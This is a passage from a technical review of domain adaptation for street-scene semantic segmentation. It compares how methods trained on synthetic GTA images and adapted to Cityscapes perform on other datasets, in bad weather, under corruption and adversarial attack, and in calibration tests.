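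Cityscapes scores can be similarly misleading about which synthetic dataset to train on. Without adaptation, the unnamed network scores 59.7 on Cityscapes when trained on Synscapes and 59.2 when trained on GTA. On WildDash2, it scores 45.5 with Synscapes and 53.7 with GTA. Synscapes was designed to resemble Cityscapes, which seems to have helped mainly on Cityscapes.

Adaptation methods differ in how much they help on other streets. When adapting from GTA to Cityscapes, VFM-UDA raised the WildDash2 score of its source-only network by 0.7 points, from 64.8 to 65.5. Its direct successor, VFM-UDA++, raised the score of its own source-only network by 3.5 points. With the large encoder, the two methods are only 1.4 points apart on Cityscapes. The feature-distance loss in VFM-UDA++ might protect general knowledge, but VFM-UDA++ also adds features at several resolutions, and the WildDash2 results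 don't separate the effects of the loss and these features.

### Earlier tests of adapted models

Researchers had started to ask this question before foundation models. Piva and Dubbelman (2021), in *Exploiting Image Translations via Ensemble Self-Supervised Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, took four methods that adapt from GTA to Cityscapes and tested the resulting models on WildDash:

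| Method | Cityscapes | WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| ADVENT | 45.5 | 25.9 |
| BDL | 48.5 | 26.6 |
| FDA | 50.5 | 31.1 |
| Their own method | 51.7 | 31.2 |

The methods rank in the same order on both datasets, but the gaps between them change. BDL's lead over ADVENT shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.7, while FDA's lead over BDL grows from 2.0 to 4.5. Piva and Dubbelman attribute these changes to how many ways each method alters the appearance of its images. ADVENT doesn't alter them, BDL uses one version of each image, and the last two methods use three. This explanation is plausible, but FDA also averages three separate networks, which usually improves results on any test.

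All four models scored about 20 points lower on WildDash than on Cityscapes. The test did not include a source-only network, so it cannot show whether adaptation helped or hurt on WildDash.

The 2023 study by Piva and colleagues does have that baseline, but its labelled source is real images (Cityscapes in the main experiment) instead of the usual synthetic ones. The unlabelled target consists of BDD and Mapillary. The test photographs come from WildDash, IDD and KITTI, which none of the methods was trained on. All the methods used the same network, DeepLabV2 with a ResNet-101 encoder, so architecture can't explain differences in their results.

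A second experiment used Mapillary as the labelled source and BDD and Cityscapes as the unlabelled target. The table gives the average mIoU over the three unseen datasets. ProDA and SAC are adaptation methods, while WildNet and RobustNet are domain generalisation methods.

| Training | Labels from Cityscapes | Labels from Mapillary |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source only | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| ProDA | 56.1 | 56.8 |
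| SAC | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| WildNet | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| RobustNet | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Labels for all three training datasets | 55.5 | 55.5 |

With Cityscapes labels, ProDA gained 14.1 points over the baseline and SAC gained 7.3. With Mapillary labels, they gained 4.7 and 0.5. (These are the paper's own figures, which can differ by 0.1 from gains calculated from the rounded scores.) Mapillary's varied labels had already provided most of what the unlabelled photographs could add. ProDA's final scores with the two label sets are within a point of each other, although the baselines are 10 points apart. Adaptation also made up for a poor choice of source in the synthetic experiments on Cityscapes.

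SAC is another example of how one dataset can give the wrong impression. It lost 1.4 points on Cityscapes, its labelled source here, but gained 7.3 on the unseen datasets, so a researcher who tested only on Cityscapes would have concluded that it did harm.

Piva and colleagues conclude that unlabelled photographs can help a model generalise as much as labelled ones. ProDA scored 0.6 points higher than the network that had labels for all three training datasets. But that network used plain supervised training, while ProDA used several stages with additional techniques, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of labels. On the datasets used in training, labels still raised the score by 3.7 points.

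They also varied the amount of unlabelled data. Using a quarter of it raised the unseen average from 42.0 to 53.4, a gain of 11.4 points, compared with 14.1 for the full set. Going from a quarter to three quarters added only 0.4 points, and the last quarter added the other 2.3. A modest number of varied photographs seems to give most of the benefit, at least for a ResNet.

These results are weaker evidence about GTA to Cityscapes than they may appear, because the networks adapted to Mapillary. Mapillary covers streets all over the world, probably including many that resemble those in WildDash and IDD, while Cityscapes covers streets in Germany. ProDA's 14.1 points are good evidence for adapting to a varied target, but the standard benchmarks don't use one.

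### Trained on GTA, tested on three sets of photographs

The usual domain generalisation test, on Cityscapes, BDD and Mapillary, shows how far progress in source-only training carries over to other streets. Wei and colleagues collected results from 2021 to 2025 for networks trained on GTA, including these:

| Year | Method | Cityscapes | BDD | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GTR-LTR | 43.7 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 40.8 |
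| 2023 | DAFormer network | 52.3 | 47.9 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| 2023 | HRDA network | 57.4 | 49.1 | 61.2 | 55.9 |
| 2024 | Rein | 67.5 | 58.8 | 68.3 | 64.9 |
| 2025 | FisherTune | 68.2 | 63.3 | 68.7 | 66.6 |
| 2025 | SoMA | 71.8 | 61.3 | 71.6 | 68.2 |
| 2025 | Rein-G with Radio-Giant | 71.9 | 62.9 | 71.7 | 68.8 |

Over these four years the score rose by 28.2 points on Cityscapes, 23.3 on BDD and 32.6 on Mapillary. Improvements in source-only training have therefore carried over to other streets far more evenly than gains from adaptation do. None of these networks trained on photographs from any of the three datasets, so Cityscapes had no advantage over the other two, except that it may have influenced DINOv2's pretraining images.

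Small differences between the top methods still depend on the dataset. SoMA scores 3.6 points higher than FisherTune on Cityscapes but 2.0 points lower on BDD. HRDA's higher resolution added 5.1 points on Cityscapes and 6.5 on Mapillary, but only 1.2 on BDD.

Adding synthetic data affects the three real datasets unevenly. Wei and colleagues trained six encoders with their method, first on GTA and then on GTA, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn. Depending on the encoder, the extra images raised the Cityscapes score by 6.0 to 8.6 points and the Mapillary score by 3.3 to 4.7. On BDD, which shows American streets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.9.

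This agrees with the 1.8-point gain from the same two additions on WildDash2. Two teams with different networks found that adding UrbanSyn and SYNTHIA improves results on Cityscapes much more than elsewhere. The reason could be European streets, the kinds of vehicle or the labelling conventions, but neither study tests which.

Work on domain generalisation continued in autumn 2026, with methods such as *Hierarchical Prompt Injector for Domain Generalization Segmentation* (2026) and *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026). The field's three-dataset test is designed to exclude models adapted to Cityscapes, since they have trained on photographs from one of the test domains. Adaptation papers could still report their final models' BDD and Mapillary scores, which would take a few hours of testing and make the two fields' results comparable.

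### Corrupted photographs

Besides showing different streets, new images can be out of focus or noisy. Cityscapes-C tests this by applying 16 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise, heavy compression and frost, to the Cityscapes photographs.

Wei and colleagues tested their method on artificially altered images at the highest severity, using a network trained on Cityscapes labels. It averaged 60.0, only 0.6 points above HGFormer, an earlier method. In the same comparison on ACDC's images of real bad weather and darkness, it scored 77.6 and HGFormer scored 67.2, a lead of 10.4 points.

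The new network copes with snow and night but fails almost completely on grainy pictures, a weakness its average score does not show. It scored 6.2 with Gaussian noise, where HGFormer scored 27.2, but 81.5 on brightened photographs and 71.7 on defocused ones.

This model was not adapted, so its results don't show what adaptation would do. Adapting from GTA to Cityscapes may not help with noise, since both datasets contain very little of it. Training on Cityscapes might help with motion blur or unusual light, because some of its photographs have them.

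### Deliberate attacks

In *Exploring Robustness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested published adapted models on Cityscapes photographs altered by an adversarial attack. Such an attack makes changes that are too small for a person to notice but are calculated to make a network fail. The researchers calculated the changes using a different network, so the attack did not require access to the model under test.

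The table shows the results for BDL with a ResNet-101 encoder. The SYNTHIA scores cover 13 classes.

| Test photographs | Adapted from GTA | Adapted from SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 48.5 | 51.4 |
| Weakest attack | 36.2 | 41.2 |
| Medium attack | 19.9 | 26.6 |
| Strongest attack | 6.5 | 11.0 |

A score of 6.5 is worse than guessing from pixel position alone.

The benchmark ranking is little help in predicting which model will still work under attack. With a VGG-16 encoder, four earlier methods adapted from GTA scored between 35.0 and 44.6 on clean photographs, and between 7.9 and 14.6 under the medium attack. Yang and colleagues also built a method that trains on altered images. It scored 40.1 on clean photographs, below three of those four, but 32.8 under the same attack.

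That method was designed to resist such attacks, so its success is no surprise, and stronger attacks might defeat it. The study shows that adaptation doesn't make a model safe from attack. The comparison doesn't include source-only models, however, so it can't show whether adaptation makes a model more or less vulnerable.

### Confidence

A car's software may need to know when the network is unsure as well as what it predicts. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence have the correct label. The usual measure sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

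ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of pixels in bin b, N is the total number of pixels, acc(b) is the share of correct predictions in the bin, and conf(b) is their average confidence. If a network is 90% confident on every pixel but right on only 70% of them, its ECE is 20 percentage points.

The mIoU doesn't measure any of this because it uses only the most probable class at each pixel. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested whether better segmentation brings better calibration, using a range of networks trained on Cityscapes labels. They used IDD to test a change of country and ACDC to test a change of weather and light.

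Newer networks' labels were clearly more robust. From Cityscapes to ACDC, mIoU error roughly doubled for newer networks and tripled for ResNets, but calibration error grew about fortyfold for all of them. Two of the networks that did best on ACDC were no better than a ResNet on Cityscapes, so here too the Cityscapes score did not reflect a real difference.

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. This changes the network's confidence but not its labels. When de Jorge and colleagues chose that number using Cityscapes, calibration improved for all networks, but the calibration error on IDD and ACDC stayed much larger than on Cityscapes. A method that chooses a separate temperature for each pixel did better under strong shifts.

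Their study doesn't include adapted models, and it is hard to guess how they would do. Self-training might make overconfidence worse, because the student is trained on the teacher's labels as if they were certain, including those that are confidently wrong. But the adapted network has also trained on photographs from the target domain, which may reduce the shift that causes the miscalibration. On a third domain such as WildDash2, self-training could worsen overconfidence without reducing the shift.

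Similarly, *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that earlier studies of reliability had left out semi-supervised segmentation, which also trains on pseudo-labels.

### Objects with no label

Streets also contain things outside the 19 classes, such as the auto-rickshaws in IDD. The benchmarks don't penalise a network for labelling one a car, because they ignore pixels outside the scored classes. A more useful network would have low confidence in its predictions for such objects.

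de Jorge and colleagues tested a related ability, which is whether the average confidence over a whole image reveals that the image comes from an unfamiliar dataset. The best network was a small ResNet-18, and this ability tended to decline as segmentation improved. A strong network may be confident on unfamiliar streets partly because it labels them well, so the result isn't entirely bad news. It does mean that nobody can infer a good warning signal from a high mIoU.

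The BRAVO challenge of 2024 combined several of these tests. As Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe it, one part measured accuracy and calibration on altered images, and the other measured the detection of objects from classes unknown in training. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) explains that the final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

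BRAVO = 2 · S · O / (S + O)

where S is the score for the known classes and O the score for unknown objects. A network with 80 on one and 20 on the other gets 32 instead of the ordinary average of 50, so it can't make up for a serious weakness with a strength elsewhere.

Vu and colleagues conclude from the challenge's nearly 100 submissions that large-scale pretraining and simple architectures were important for reliability. This fits the WildDash2 comparison of MIC with the unadapted DINOv2 network, where pretraining also mattered more than adaptation.

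Some newer tests also include classes the networks weren't trained on. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) compares networks that can recognise a class from its written name. They are trained on seven Cityscapes classes and tested on all 19 classes in ACDC's bad-weather images. The earlier methods in the comparison score between 36.6 and 42.6. The best of them averages 68.3 on seven common classes, including road, sky and car, and 27.6 on the other 12. Many of those 12 are small or rare and would be harder even if the networks had trained on them.

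Neither the corruption tests of Wei and colleagues nor the calibration tests of de Jorge and colleagues included a model adapted from synthetic images, and the main findings of the BRAVO challenge do not concern adaptation. A team that already has a source-only network and an adapted one of the same design could fill these gaps with little new training by running both on Cityscapes-C, measuring their calibration on ACDC and comparing their confidence on unknown objects.

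## Do methods that win on synthetic-to-real tests also win on other kinds of shift?

Methods that win on synthetic-to-real tests do not reliably win on other kinds of shift. In 2021, researchers retrained eight adaptation methods for bad weather instead of the synthetic-to-real shift, and six did worse than a network with no adaptation. Newer self-training methods do much better at night and in bad weather, and the leading ones rank in the same order there as on the synthetic-to-real benchmarks. It is less clear how much of that success comes from adaptation.

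### Seasons and cities in 2016

Hoffman and colleagues used the same network design and adaptation method for all three of their shifts: synthetic to real images, between seasons in SYNTHIA, and between cities in Cityscapes. They trained an oracle only for the synthetic-to-real shift, so the last column below uses a cruder measure, the gain as a share of the difference between the source-only score and 100.

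| Shift | Source-only | Adapted | Gain in points | Share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA to Cityscapes | 21.1 | 27.1 | 6.0 | 7.6% |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | 14.7 | 17.0 | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| Between seasons, average of six pairs | 61.5 | 64.2 | 2.7 | 7.0% |
| Between cities | 64.0 | 67.8 | 3.8 | 10.6% |

The method gains the most points on GTA, but its largest gain relative to the room for improvement is on the change of city. Its gain on SYNTHIA is the smallest by both measures. Testing only on GTA would have led someone to expect too much from the method between seasons, and testing only on SYNTHIA too little.

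The city result may overstate how well the method works, because Hoffman and colleagues seem to have adapted the network to the same validation photographs they tested it on. For GTA, they adapted it to the Cityscapes training photographs instead.

The method also fixed different errors in the two cases. Road accounted for a third of the gain when the source was GTA. In the new cities, the network trained on Cityscapes labels already scored 96.2 on road, and more than half of the gain came from terrain, walls, trains and buses.

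The seasonal average hides a wide spread:

| Labelled season to unlabelled season | Source-only | Adapted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer to autumn | 71.8 | 71.6 | −0.2 |
| Autumn to summer | 72.8 | 76.4 | +3.6 |
| Summer to winter | 53.5 | 53.1 | −0.4 |
| Winter to summer | 59.5 | 62.5 | +3.0 |
| Autumn to winter | 51.9 | 59.6 | +7.7 |
| Winter to autumn | 59.3 | 62.0 | +2.7 |

Adaptation lowered the score in two of the six pairs, but the drops were small enough that they could be due to chance. Nearly half of the total gain came from one pair, autumn to winter. The summer-to-winter pair has the same target and scored only 1.6 points higher before adaptation, yet it gained nothing.

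Much of this comes from the fence class. Before adaptation, the network trained on summer images scored 66.1 for fences in winter images, and the one trained on autumn images scored 31.7. Adaptation raised the autumn network's score to 72.7, which accounts for 3.2 of the 7.7 points. So the method mostly helped where the source-only network was unusually weak, and the size of the seasonal change did not predict the gain well.

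Averaged over the six pairs, cars were the only class of the 13 that got worse after adaptation. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this is because SYNTHIA's cars look almost the same all year, which left adaptation nothing to correct. The roads turn white in winter, but the cars have no snow on them.

### Eight methods in fog, rain, snow and darkness

The most direct test of whether methods carry over came five years later, when Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) released *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 labelled street photographs split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Hoyer and colleagues report that labelling one image taken in such conditions takes 3.3 hours, more than twice as long as a Cityscapes photograph. A method that avoids labelling would therefore save more work here than on the usual benchmark.

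Sakaridis and colleagues trained eight leading adaptation methods on labelled Cityscapes photographs and unlabelled ACDC ones. All eight used the same DeepLabV2-based network, and each ran with the default settings its developers had chosen for synthetic-to-real adaptation.

The table compares the ACDC scores of four of the eight methods with their scores on GTA to Cityscapes. The source-only network for ACDC is a DeepLabV2 trained on Cityscapes labels, which is also the oracle for GTA to Cityscapes. It scores 65.1 on Cityscapes and 38.0 on ACDC.

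| Model | GTA to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| AdaptSegNet (output alignment) | 42.4 | 33.4 |
| ADVENT | 45.5 | 32.7 |
| BDL | 48.5 | 37.7 |
| FDA | 50.5 | 45.7 |
| Oracle | 65.1 | 55.3 |

Output alignment closed about 20% of the gap when adapting from GTA, but on ACDC it lost 4.6 points, which widened the gap by 27%. Of the four methods missing from the table, only CLAN beat the source-only network, with 39.0. MRNet scored 36.1, SIM 34.6 and CRST 32.8. All eight methods averaged 36.5, which is 1.5 points below the source-only network.

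Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that a method's rank on either synthetic benchmark poorly predicts its rank on ACDC. In the table, the source-only network ranks last of five on GTA but second on ACDC, and the comparison with that network matters most to a user. Among the other four methods, only the bottom two swap places.

FDA was the clear exception. It alters the source images using a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns. It gained 7.7 points and closed 45% of the gap, but part of that gain may come from averaging three networks, since the source-only model was a single network. FDA still scored below a DeepLabV2 trained on 100 labelled ACDC photographs, which reached 47.1.

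A few classes account for some of the failures. MRNet's IoU for sky fell from 44.2 to 5.0, which alone lowered its mIoU by 2.1 points, slightly more than its whole deficit. ADVENT's IoU for sky fell to 18.3. ADVENT encourages the network to be more certain of its predictions, which makes matters worse if the network mistakes a black sky for a building. CRST, a self-training method, did well on sky but lost over 25 points of IoU each on trucks, buses and bicycles.

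Sakaridis and colleagues also trained seven of the methods separately for each condition:

| Condition | Source-only | Average of the seven | FDA | Oracle | Methods above source-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.5 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 52.2 | 5 of 7 |
| Night | 30.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 45.4 | 4 of 7 |
| Rain | 44.5 | 47.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 | 4 of 7 |
| Snow | 40.2 | 37.2 | 46.9 | 56.8 | 1 of 7 |

Adaptation failed to beat the source-only network in 14 of these 28 cases. Snow was the worst condition for adaptation, even though the source-only network did better in snow than in fog or darkness. One reason may be that snow makes roads and pavements look alike. Even networks trained on labelled photographs of a single condition scored lowest on both classes in snow.

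Nobody retuned the six failing methods for bad weather, and different loss weights might have made some of them work. But a user with no labelled photographs of snow could not have retuned them reliably either, so the results with default settings are a reasonable guide to what that user would have got.

Methods designed for darkness did better. GCMA, which adapts from Cityscapes to a set of night photographs called Dark Zurich, scored 53.4 on ACDC without training on any ACDC images, compared with 43.7 for the best network trained on Cityscapes alone. GCMA has the advantage of also using daytime photographs of the same places, but its success suggests that the problem lay with the particular methods and not with adaptation to bad conditions in general.

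The ranking of networks can also change from one test set to another. When both are trained on Cityscapes, HRNet scores 80.4 on Cityscapes, 15.3 points more than DeepLabV2, but on ACDC it scores 35.3 to DeepLabV2's 38.0.

### The reply from newer methods

The best methods of 2021 and 2022 on the synthetic benchmarks also set records at night and in bad weather, which is a point in the benchmarks' favour. The table gives adapted scores, mostly from *MIC*. The DACS score on ACDC comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*. Dark Zurich has 2,416 unlabelled night photographs for training and 151 for testing.

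| Method | GTA to Cityscapes | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to Dark Zurich | Cityscapes to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVENT | 45.5 | 41.2 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| DACS | 52.1 | 48.3 | – | 41.2 |
| DAFormer | 68.3 | 60.9 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 73.8 | 65.8 | 55.9 | 68.0 |
| MIC | 75.9 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 70.4 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column. DAFormer, HRDA and MIC also beat specialised methods that train on extra photographs of the same places in daylight or clear weather. The best scores from those specialised methods were 44.3 on Dark Zurich and 53.4 on ACDC, the latter from GCMA.

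In each of these comparisons, the method that wins on the synthetic benchmarks also wins on the other shifts, but the size of its lead does not carry over. HRDA is ahead of DAFormer by 5.5 points when adapting from GTA, 2.1 on Dark Zurich and 12.6 on ACDC. MIC's lead over HRDA is largest on Dark Zurich, at 4.3 points.

The results in the four columns are also less independent than they appear, because DAFormer, HRDA and MIC come largely from one team and each later method builds on the one before. If an early component happens to suit street photographs in general, all three methods benefit from it.

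The bigger problem is that the table has no source-only scores for these networks on Dark Zurich or ACDC, and the main comparisons in both papers omit them too. A rough estimate shows why this matters. Trained on GTA alone, the DAFormer network scores 51.6 on Cityscapes, 17.3 points more than DeepLabV2's 34.3. If it had the same lead on ACDC, where DeepLabV2 scores 38.0, it would score 55.3 without adaptation, almost the same as DAFormer's adapted score of 55.4.

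The true source-only score could be several points higher or lower, so the table can't show whether DAFormer's adaptation succeeded or failed. The evidence for HRDA and MIC is stronger. With GTA as the training data, HRDA's multi-resolution training raised the source-only score by only 3.9 points, so it is hard to explain a 12.6-point lead on ACDC by a better network alone.

DACS allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the older network. It scores 15.5 points above the source-only DeepLabV2 when adapting from GTA, or roughly 54% of the gap, but only 3.2 points above it on ACDC, or roughly 18%. DAFormer, HRDA and MIC all build on DACS's self-training loop, so the basic method they share does help in bad weather, but much less.

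Masking can also be judged fairly, since MIC and HRDA share a network. It helped on all four benchmarks, though not with the same settings. In MIC's experiments, the student either sees masked photographs from the target, masked images from the source, or both:

| Masked images | GTA to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC (validation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 65.3 |
| Source only | 71.1 | 66.5 |
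| Target only | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Source and target | 74.5 | 68.0 |

Masking source images lowers the score by 2.7 points when GTA is the source but raises it by 1.2 when Cityscapes is. According to the paper, the network learns from masked images what usually surrounds an object. Those surroundings are similar in Cityscapes and ACDC, which have some photographs from the same city, but the streets in GTA are arranged differently. Keeping the best setting from GTA would have given a gain of 1.6 points on ACDC instead of 2.7. The team also turned off random colour changes for night photographs, because these changes can destroy what little contrast a dark image has.

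### The latest bad-weather results

By September 2026, the score on Cityscapes to ACDC had reached 75.7, higher than the 75.0 that HRNet scored in 2021 using all 1,600 ACDC training labels. However, the newer network is much stronger than HRNet.

Li and colleagues got this result by adding one step to MIC. They divide each image into 64 patches and, for each background class such as road or sky, measure the gap between the teacher's two highest class probabilities. A larger gap means a clearer prediction. They then copy pixels from the clearer half of the patches over pixels of the same class in the other half. The labels don't change, so the student has to recognise a road even when part of its surface looks different.

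With three DAFormer runs per setting, this raised the average validation score from 62.6 to 64.5. Copying between different classes, with the labels changed to match, lowered it to 60.5.

Li and colleagues developed their method for bad weather. Roads, pavements and sky have no fixed shape, so a network has to recognise them largely by texture, which rain, fog and snow can hide. This problem matters less in synthetic images. They suspect that the method helps less in severe darkness, and they saw a similar weakness on Dark Zurich. A method can therefore fail to carry over even from one kind of bad weather to another.

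Much of the progress since MIC comes from the encoder. MIC with a DINOv3 encoder scores 1.3 to 2.0 points below the new method, depending on the test photographs. That would put this version of MIC three to four points above the published 70.4, so the new encoder added more than the new adaptation step.

Li and colleagues also retrained MIC with its original type of encoder and got 65.0 on the ACDC validation photographs, 3.0 points below the published figure. They attribute the shortfall to a pretrained checkpoint that is no longer available. The shortfall is larger than the 2.7 points that masking adds in the original experiment. They tuned their own method's settings on the labelled validation photographs, so it benefited from target labels in the same way as most methods on GTA to Cityscapes.

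### From real streets to other real streets

Fewer recent tests cover adaptation between two sets of ordinary daytime photographs. Englert and colleagues ran one in 2025 because a carmaker might want to move a network to a new region without first labelling photographs there. Adapting from BDD to Cityscapes raised the score from 77.7 to 80.3, but when the labelled photographs came from BDD, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC together, the score fell from 83.0 to 82.7 with adaptation.

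The first result closes 36% of the gap to the oracle's 85.0, compared with 61% from GTA. Across the five sets of labelled images that the team tried, the gain shrinks as the starting score rises, whether the images are rendered or real, so this difference is not good evidence that adaptation works better on rendered images. BDD's gain, for example, lies between the 4.9 points from a start of 75.9 with a mix that includes Synscapes and the 1.8 points from a start of 79.7 with UrbanSyn.

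For this network and this target, the benefit of adaptation seems to depend less on whether the source images are real than on how well a network trained on them already performs on Cityscapes. Five results without repeated runs are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that adaptation works especially well with synthetic images.

Adaptation did help the network trained on the three real sources when Englert and colleagues added a few target labels. With 186 labelled Cityscapes photographs, the network scored 83.5 without adaptation and 84.7 with it, which matches its score when trained on all 2,975 labelled photographs. The unlabelled photographs had not helped on their own, but they did when the network also trained on some examples of how Cityscapes labels its streets.

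The team thinks adaptation will mainly be worthwhile where labelled sources are scarce and the target is very different from them, a combination they consider rare in ordinary driving. They also note that UDA-Bench, a standardised 2024 comparison of adaptation methods, found limited gains from adding more unlabelled target images, similar to their own result on Cityscapes.

### Tests outside driving

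Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested a much wider range of shifts. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, has eight datasets and none of them uses semantic segmentation:

| Task | Type | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Classification | Camera location |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Classification | Hospital |
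| Land use in satellite images | Classification | Region and year |
| Wealth estimated from satellite images | Regression | Country, town or countryside |
| Wheat heads in field photographs | Detection | Farm and time |
| Biological activity of molecules | Classification | Molecular structure |
| Toxic online comments | Classification | Group mentioned in the comment |
| Sentiment of product reviews | Classification | Reviewer |

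The team added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to the existing labelled data. They tried three families of methods: domain alignment, self-training, and extra pretraining on the unlabelled data. These methods had worked well when the shift was from photographs to sketches, or from handwritten digits to street signs.

On WILDS, many of the methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled source data. Sagawa and colleagues report clear successes on only two of the eight datasets, tissue slides and satellite images of land use, both of which are image classification tasks. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation, such as random changes to an image's colours. Researchers know how to alter a photograph without changing its correct label, but this is much harder with a molecule or a sentence. Pseudo-labels also need some adjustment for tasks without classes, such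 as estimating wealth.

These results are a reason for caution about adaptation in general, but they are weaker evidence about the street benchmarks, for two reasons. The street methods are designed to label every pixel, and most of their techniques, such as pasting in objects and masking parts of the image, have no counterpart in a dataset of reviews. Some WILDS tasks are also harder by design. In the camera-trap task, the unlabelled photographs come from extra cameras outside the test set, so the methods cannot adapt to the test locations.

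WILDS has stricter rules for tuning too. Researchers choose their settings on labelled validation data from separate domains, such as a hospital that appears in neither the labelled training data nor the test data. Adaptation to Cityscapes might also look less successful if researchers had to tune on photographs of a different city and keep those settings.

Masking carries over to some classification tasks. *MIC* tests it on Office-Home, a classification benchmark of everyday objects pictured in four styles, including drawings and product photographs. Masking raised the average accuracy of a leading adaptation method from 84.3% to 86.2% over the 12 pairs of styles. The largest gain was 9.4 points, in adaptation from art to clip art, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points in two pairs. In object detection, masking raised another method's score from 44.0 to 47.6 in adaptation from Cityscapes to artificial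 fog.

All these comparisons add masking to a method that already adapts, so they show that one adaptation method beats another, but not that either beats a well-trained source-only model. The detection study by Kay and colleagues found that a method can outperform other adaptation methods and still do worse than that baseline.

### Why gains might fail to carry over

One possible reason is that rendered images differ from photographs in a consistent way. Every GTA frame comes from the same game engine, so a single correction to colours and textures can improve all of them. ACDC's photographs don't share a single flaw, because fog reduces contrast while night leaves most of the picture black.

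The separate tests on each condition support this. Seven methods scored 1.0 point lower on average than the source-only network when they adapted to all four conditions at once, but 1.0 point higher when they adapted to one condition at a time. This isn't proof, because the single-condition training runs were also shorter, and adapting to snow alone did not help.

Bad conditions also remove information. A game frame shows the street clearly, if not realistically, but a night photograph may not show the edge of the pavement at all. ACDC's annotators used a second photograph of the same place in good conditions to label areas they had first left blank. The network gets only the photograph taken in bad conditions, so some of the correct answers may not be visible in its input. This would help explain why DeepLabV2 reaches only 55.3 on ACDC even when trained with the labels, about 10 points below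 its score on Cityscapes.

Another common explanation is that the synthetic benchmarks are easy because both domains show the same classes in a similar layout. Hoyer and colleagues rely on this similarity when they train on large crops, reasoning that riders sit on bicycles and pavements run beside roads in any domain. This explanation is plausible for the poor results on WILDS, where many tasks have no layout to share. But it cannot explain the failures on ACDC. ACDC has the same classes as Cityscapes, and its streets resemble those in Cityscapes more closely than GTA's do, so by this argument adapting to it should have been easier.

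The low starting score explains some cases better than others. It fits the results of Englert and colleagues, where the target stays the same and the gain shrinks as the baseline improves. It doesn't fit the comparison between GTA and ACDC, because DeepLabV2 starts at similar scores, 36.6 on GTA and 38.0 on ACDC. The gap to the oracle is smaller on ACDC, at 17.3 points compared with 28.5 on GTA. That could explain smaller gains on ACDC, but not why six methods made results worse.

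Years of tuning on the same two benchmarks probably account for some of that harm. Researchers had settled on loss weights, training lengths and augmentations that worked for game frames, and MIC's experiments show that the best choices for weather are different. If so, retuning could fix part of the problem, but only for people who have labelled photographs of the new conditions. Labelling 100 photographs at 3.3 hours each would take about 330 hours, and in 2021 a network trained directly on that many beat all eight adapted models.
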